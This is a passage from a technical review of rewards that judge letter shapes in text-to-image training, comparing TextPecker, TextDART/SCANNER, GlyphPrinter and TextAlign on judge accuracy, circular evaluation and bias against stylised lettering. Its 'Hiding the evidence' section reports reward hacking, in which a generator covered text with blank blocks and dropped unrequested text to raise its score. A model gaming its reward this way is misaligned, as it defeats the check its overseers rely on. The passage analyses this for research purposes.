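*VAR RL Done Right* describes a simpler, related method that concentrates the updates on the parts of the image inside the detected text boxes, without comparing the boxes with one another. This raised NextFlow's share of correct words from 0.686 to 0.707 after 400 updates.

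There is some evidence that inspecting letter shapes itself helps. Hu and colleagues compared two ordinary Flow-GRPO runs that differed only in the reader, PaddleOCR or TextDART. Both improved at a similar rate at first, but the PaddleOCR run later levelled off and then declined, while the TextDART run kept improving. They attribute this to an OCR reader having little left to correct once most words are nearly right. If they are right, inspecting shapes matters most for generators that already spell well.

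In the table, the TextPecker-trained FLUX.1-dev had no better structural quality than the OCR-trained one on TextPecker's own test set (0.836 and 0.838), whereas Zhu and colleagues had found an improvement. Hu and colleagues used different settings, including penalizing each malformed letter once instead of five times, which may have weakened the TextPecker reward.

### Learning from regions that people marked

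GlyphPrinter uses no automatic judge during preference training. Shuai and colleagues first fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to follow a template in which the user supplies each piece of text as a plain rendered image, along with its position. They then generated ten pictures for each of nearly 900 prompts, filling the templates with English letters and Chinese characters. Annotators compared every character with the correct rendering and outlined the faulty regions. After the team removed unattractive pictures, 7,117 remained.

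Ordinary preference training would choose the better of two whole pictures, and this can teach the wrong lesson. If the text is "12345", and one picture gets "123" right while another gets "45" right, the first wins and the model learns to imitate its bad "45". GlyphPrinter compares regions instead. For a region M, let

e(M) = ‖v − v_θ‖² − ‖v − v_ref‖², counting only the pixels in M

where v is the correct velocity, v_θ the trained model's prediction and v_ref the prediction from before preference training. Training minimises

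−log σ(−k · (e(correct region) − e(faulty region)))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and k is a positive constant. The model gets better at predicting the well-drawn region and worse at predicting the faulty one. The two regions can be the same spot in two pictures or different spots in one picture.

During generation, the software can exaggerate the effect by extending the difference between the models before and after preference training. It does this only inside the text regions.

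On a scale of 1 to 10, human raters scored the model's glyph accuracy at 7.53 before preference training and 8.31 afterwards. Their ratings of the pictures' beauty barely changed, from 7.95 to 7.91. The glyph ratings are the most direct human evidence that any of these methods improves the letters themselves. X-Omni, the closest to an OCR-trained competitor in the study, scored 5.90 for its glyphs, but it is a different generator and had no template to follow, so the gap is weak evidence about the reward.

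On a test of complex Chinese characters, the model got 70% of the texts right before this stage, 75% after imitating only the correct regions, and 80% after also learning from the faulty ones. Exaggerating the effect during generation raised accuracy to 83%.

### When the judge marks its own pupils

In the main TextPecker results, the model that supplied the reward also measured structural quality and text match. If it fails to detect some kind of broken letter, training won't remove that defect and the evaluation won't count it. The outside benchmarks avoid this problem, but they score only the text string, not the shapes of the letters. On three of them, the TextPecker reward beat the OCR reward in nine of eleven comparisons, so the improvement in spelling looks genuine, but the evidence for better letter shapes comes only from TextPecker's own scores.

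On CVTG-2K, the TextPecker-trained Stable Diffusion scored 0.083 higher than the OCR-trained version on correct words but, oddly, 0.078 lower on TextPecker's text match. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that OCR-based measures overrate flawed letters. That explanation fits badly, since TextPecker's scores for how well the letters were formed were about equal for the two models (0.944 and 0.943). Extra words in the images could produce the same pattern, because the text match penalizes them.

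A second ablation, on Stable Diffusion, seems to show a much larger benefit from the new reader, with structural quality rising from 0.910 to 0.956. According to the caption, all the scores come from a version of the judge built on another model, InternVL3, but those for the untrained and fully trained generator match the Qwen3-VL version's to the third decimal. The table may mix scores from two judges that differ by 0.03 on the OCR-trained model, so the FLUX.1-dev ablation is safer to rely on.

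Hu and colleagues tested several of the judges on their own annotated set, which shows how well the judges work on pictures that someone else collected. The table gives the F1 score for finding malformed characters.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaddleOCR (PP-OCRv5) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| TextPecker | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| TextDART | 0.78 | 0.83 |

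TextPecker had scored 0.86 and 0.93 on its own test set. Part of the drop may come from the two teams counting malformed characters differently, but TextPecker still missed about half of the malformed English characters in the new pictures. TextDART has an advantage here because its developers built the test set, and nobody has yet tested it on anyone else's. General models have improved since 2025 but remain well behind the specialised judges.

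TextDART is also the metric in the last column of the FLUX.1-dev table, so it scores models that were trained against it. Hu and colleagues therefore added the blind vote on Qwen-Image. Voters preferred both newer rewards to plain OCR, but they were not asked separately about letter shape.

*TextAlign* uses PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, rather than the reward model, to read the images in its main evaluation. This removes the circularity, but the evaluation again measures only spelling. For long texts, the paper reports results read by Qwen3.5-9B, which also supplied the training reward by default.

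### Intended style and accidental damage

A designer may join the strokes of two letters, replace an o with a coffee cup or make a title drip like paint. These letters depart from the standard shapes on purpose, but the judges cannot reliably distinguish them from malformed letters. TextPecker and TextDART receive only the picture. The judge in TextAlign also receives the requested words, but not the requested style.

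Zhu and colleagues tested TextPecker on pictures from another generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

| Kind of picture | Finding malformed characters (F1) | Share of well-formed text recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.752 | 0.833 |
| Low contrast | 0.800 | 0.839 |
| Extreme stylisation | 0.571 | 0.577 |

The fall from 0.752 to 0.571 could come from missed defects, false alarms, or both. The last column is more worrying for a reward because it shows that TextPecker recovered only 58% of the heavily stylised text that annotators considered sound, slightly less than the same model recovered before the team trained it. Each word it fails to recover lowers the text match, and each false alarm is penalised fivefold in the structural score. A generator trained on this reward would probably learn to avoid such lettering. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that artistic text conflicts with their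 aim of consistent structure, and leave this as an open problem.

Ordinary slanted text should fare better. The artificial examples of good text include moderate skew and rotation, and a fifth of them have curved layouts. They leave out shadows and three-dimensional letters, so those effects may be riskier. TextDART's training pictures include rotated text, text in perspective and a lot of artistic lettering, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by style. TextAlign's question about misshapen characters lists warped baselines as a defect, so an arched shop name could lose marks even when the prompt asked for an arch.

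No team has checked whether these rewards make lettering less slanted or less decorative. After training, the best generator in *TextAlign* still produced readable handwriting and artistic text, with word scores of 0.94 and 0.88 respectively. But a model that had turned every script into neat print could get the same scores.

A reward that inspects letter shapes also carries the opposite risk, that it penalises readable letters for their style. Zhu and colleagues define a defect as distortion that hinders recognition, and TextDART's instructions likewise reserve the marker for characters that are both flawed and unrecognisable. A clumsy, lopsided letter that anyone can read should therefore pass. GlyphPrinter's annotators compared each character with a correct rendering, which is a stricter standard and leaves less room for style.

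### Hiding the evidence

At least one of the new judges has already led to reward hacking. Hu and colleagues tried several weightings of the KL penalty in SCANNER. When they weighted text and background equally, the model began to cover text with plain blocks, which avoided the penalty for malformed letters. When they weighted the background twice as heavily as the text, the blocks disappeared from their samples. When they removed the KL penalty from the text regions, the model added letters and garbled signs that nobody had asked for.

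The reward formula suggests that covering text raises the score only when the prompt didn't ask for that text. A requested text that is missing gets a reward of 0, which is no better than a garbled one. For unrequested text, such as the small print on a package, absence counts as a perfect 1, so a blank label scores higher than a badly written one. TextPecker's reward creates a similar incentive, because unrequested words lower the text match and malformed ones also lower the structural score. Covering or deleting small background text can easily improve both.

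Hu and colleagues measure unrequested text by averaging TextDART's letter scores over only the pictures that contain any. Their method raised that average on FLUX.1-dev from 0.281 to 0.653. Some of the rise could come from the model leaving out text it would have drawn badly, although the team's samples do include clean, unrequested lettering.

The blocks appear in sample pictures from one ablation, with no count of how often they occur. The runs were also fairly short, at 320 to 360 steps. Longer training might produce other exploits, as it did with the OCR reward.

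### Letters of the right shape and the wrong size

These rewards do little to prevent the best-documented effect of OCR training, which is that text becomes larger and straighter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether the position, size and arrangement of the text match the prompt. The scores in TextPecker and TextAlign have no term for size either. A perfectly formed "diamond sale" that covers the whole window gets the maximum score from all three.

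Rewards that inspect letter shapes may even add a reason to enlarge the text. If large letters are easier to draw well, a reward for clean shapes would favour them even when the judge reads small ones perfectly. SCANNER's heavier KL penalty on the background should limit this somewhat. But the layout forms in the early, noisy steps, where SCANNER still relies mainly on the score for the whole picture.

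A reward that inspects letter shapes still damages the rest of the picture. Zhu and colleagues write that training on text rewards alone, including their own, inevitably lowers aesthetic and image quality, so they added preference scores. Adding such scores can make the text less accurate. When Hu and colleagues added similar scores to the TextPecker reward on Qwen-Image-2512, the share of correct words fell from 0.870 to 0.849. With TextDART and SCANNER, it held steady at 0.878 and 0.880.

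The existing kind of judge could check size, since TextDART, like PaddleOCR, already outputs the corners of every piece of text. Hu and colleagues propose, as a next step, comparing these corners with the layout in the prompt. But prompts such as "a jewelry store window with a decal" rarely specify how large the decal should be.

GlyphPrinter avoids the problem because the user specifies where each text goes, and the attention mechanism ties each rendered text to its region. The model therefore has much less freedom to raise its score by enlarging a sign. However, someone has to plan the layout before the image is generated, and Shuai and colleagues report that very small characters are still less accurate.
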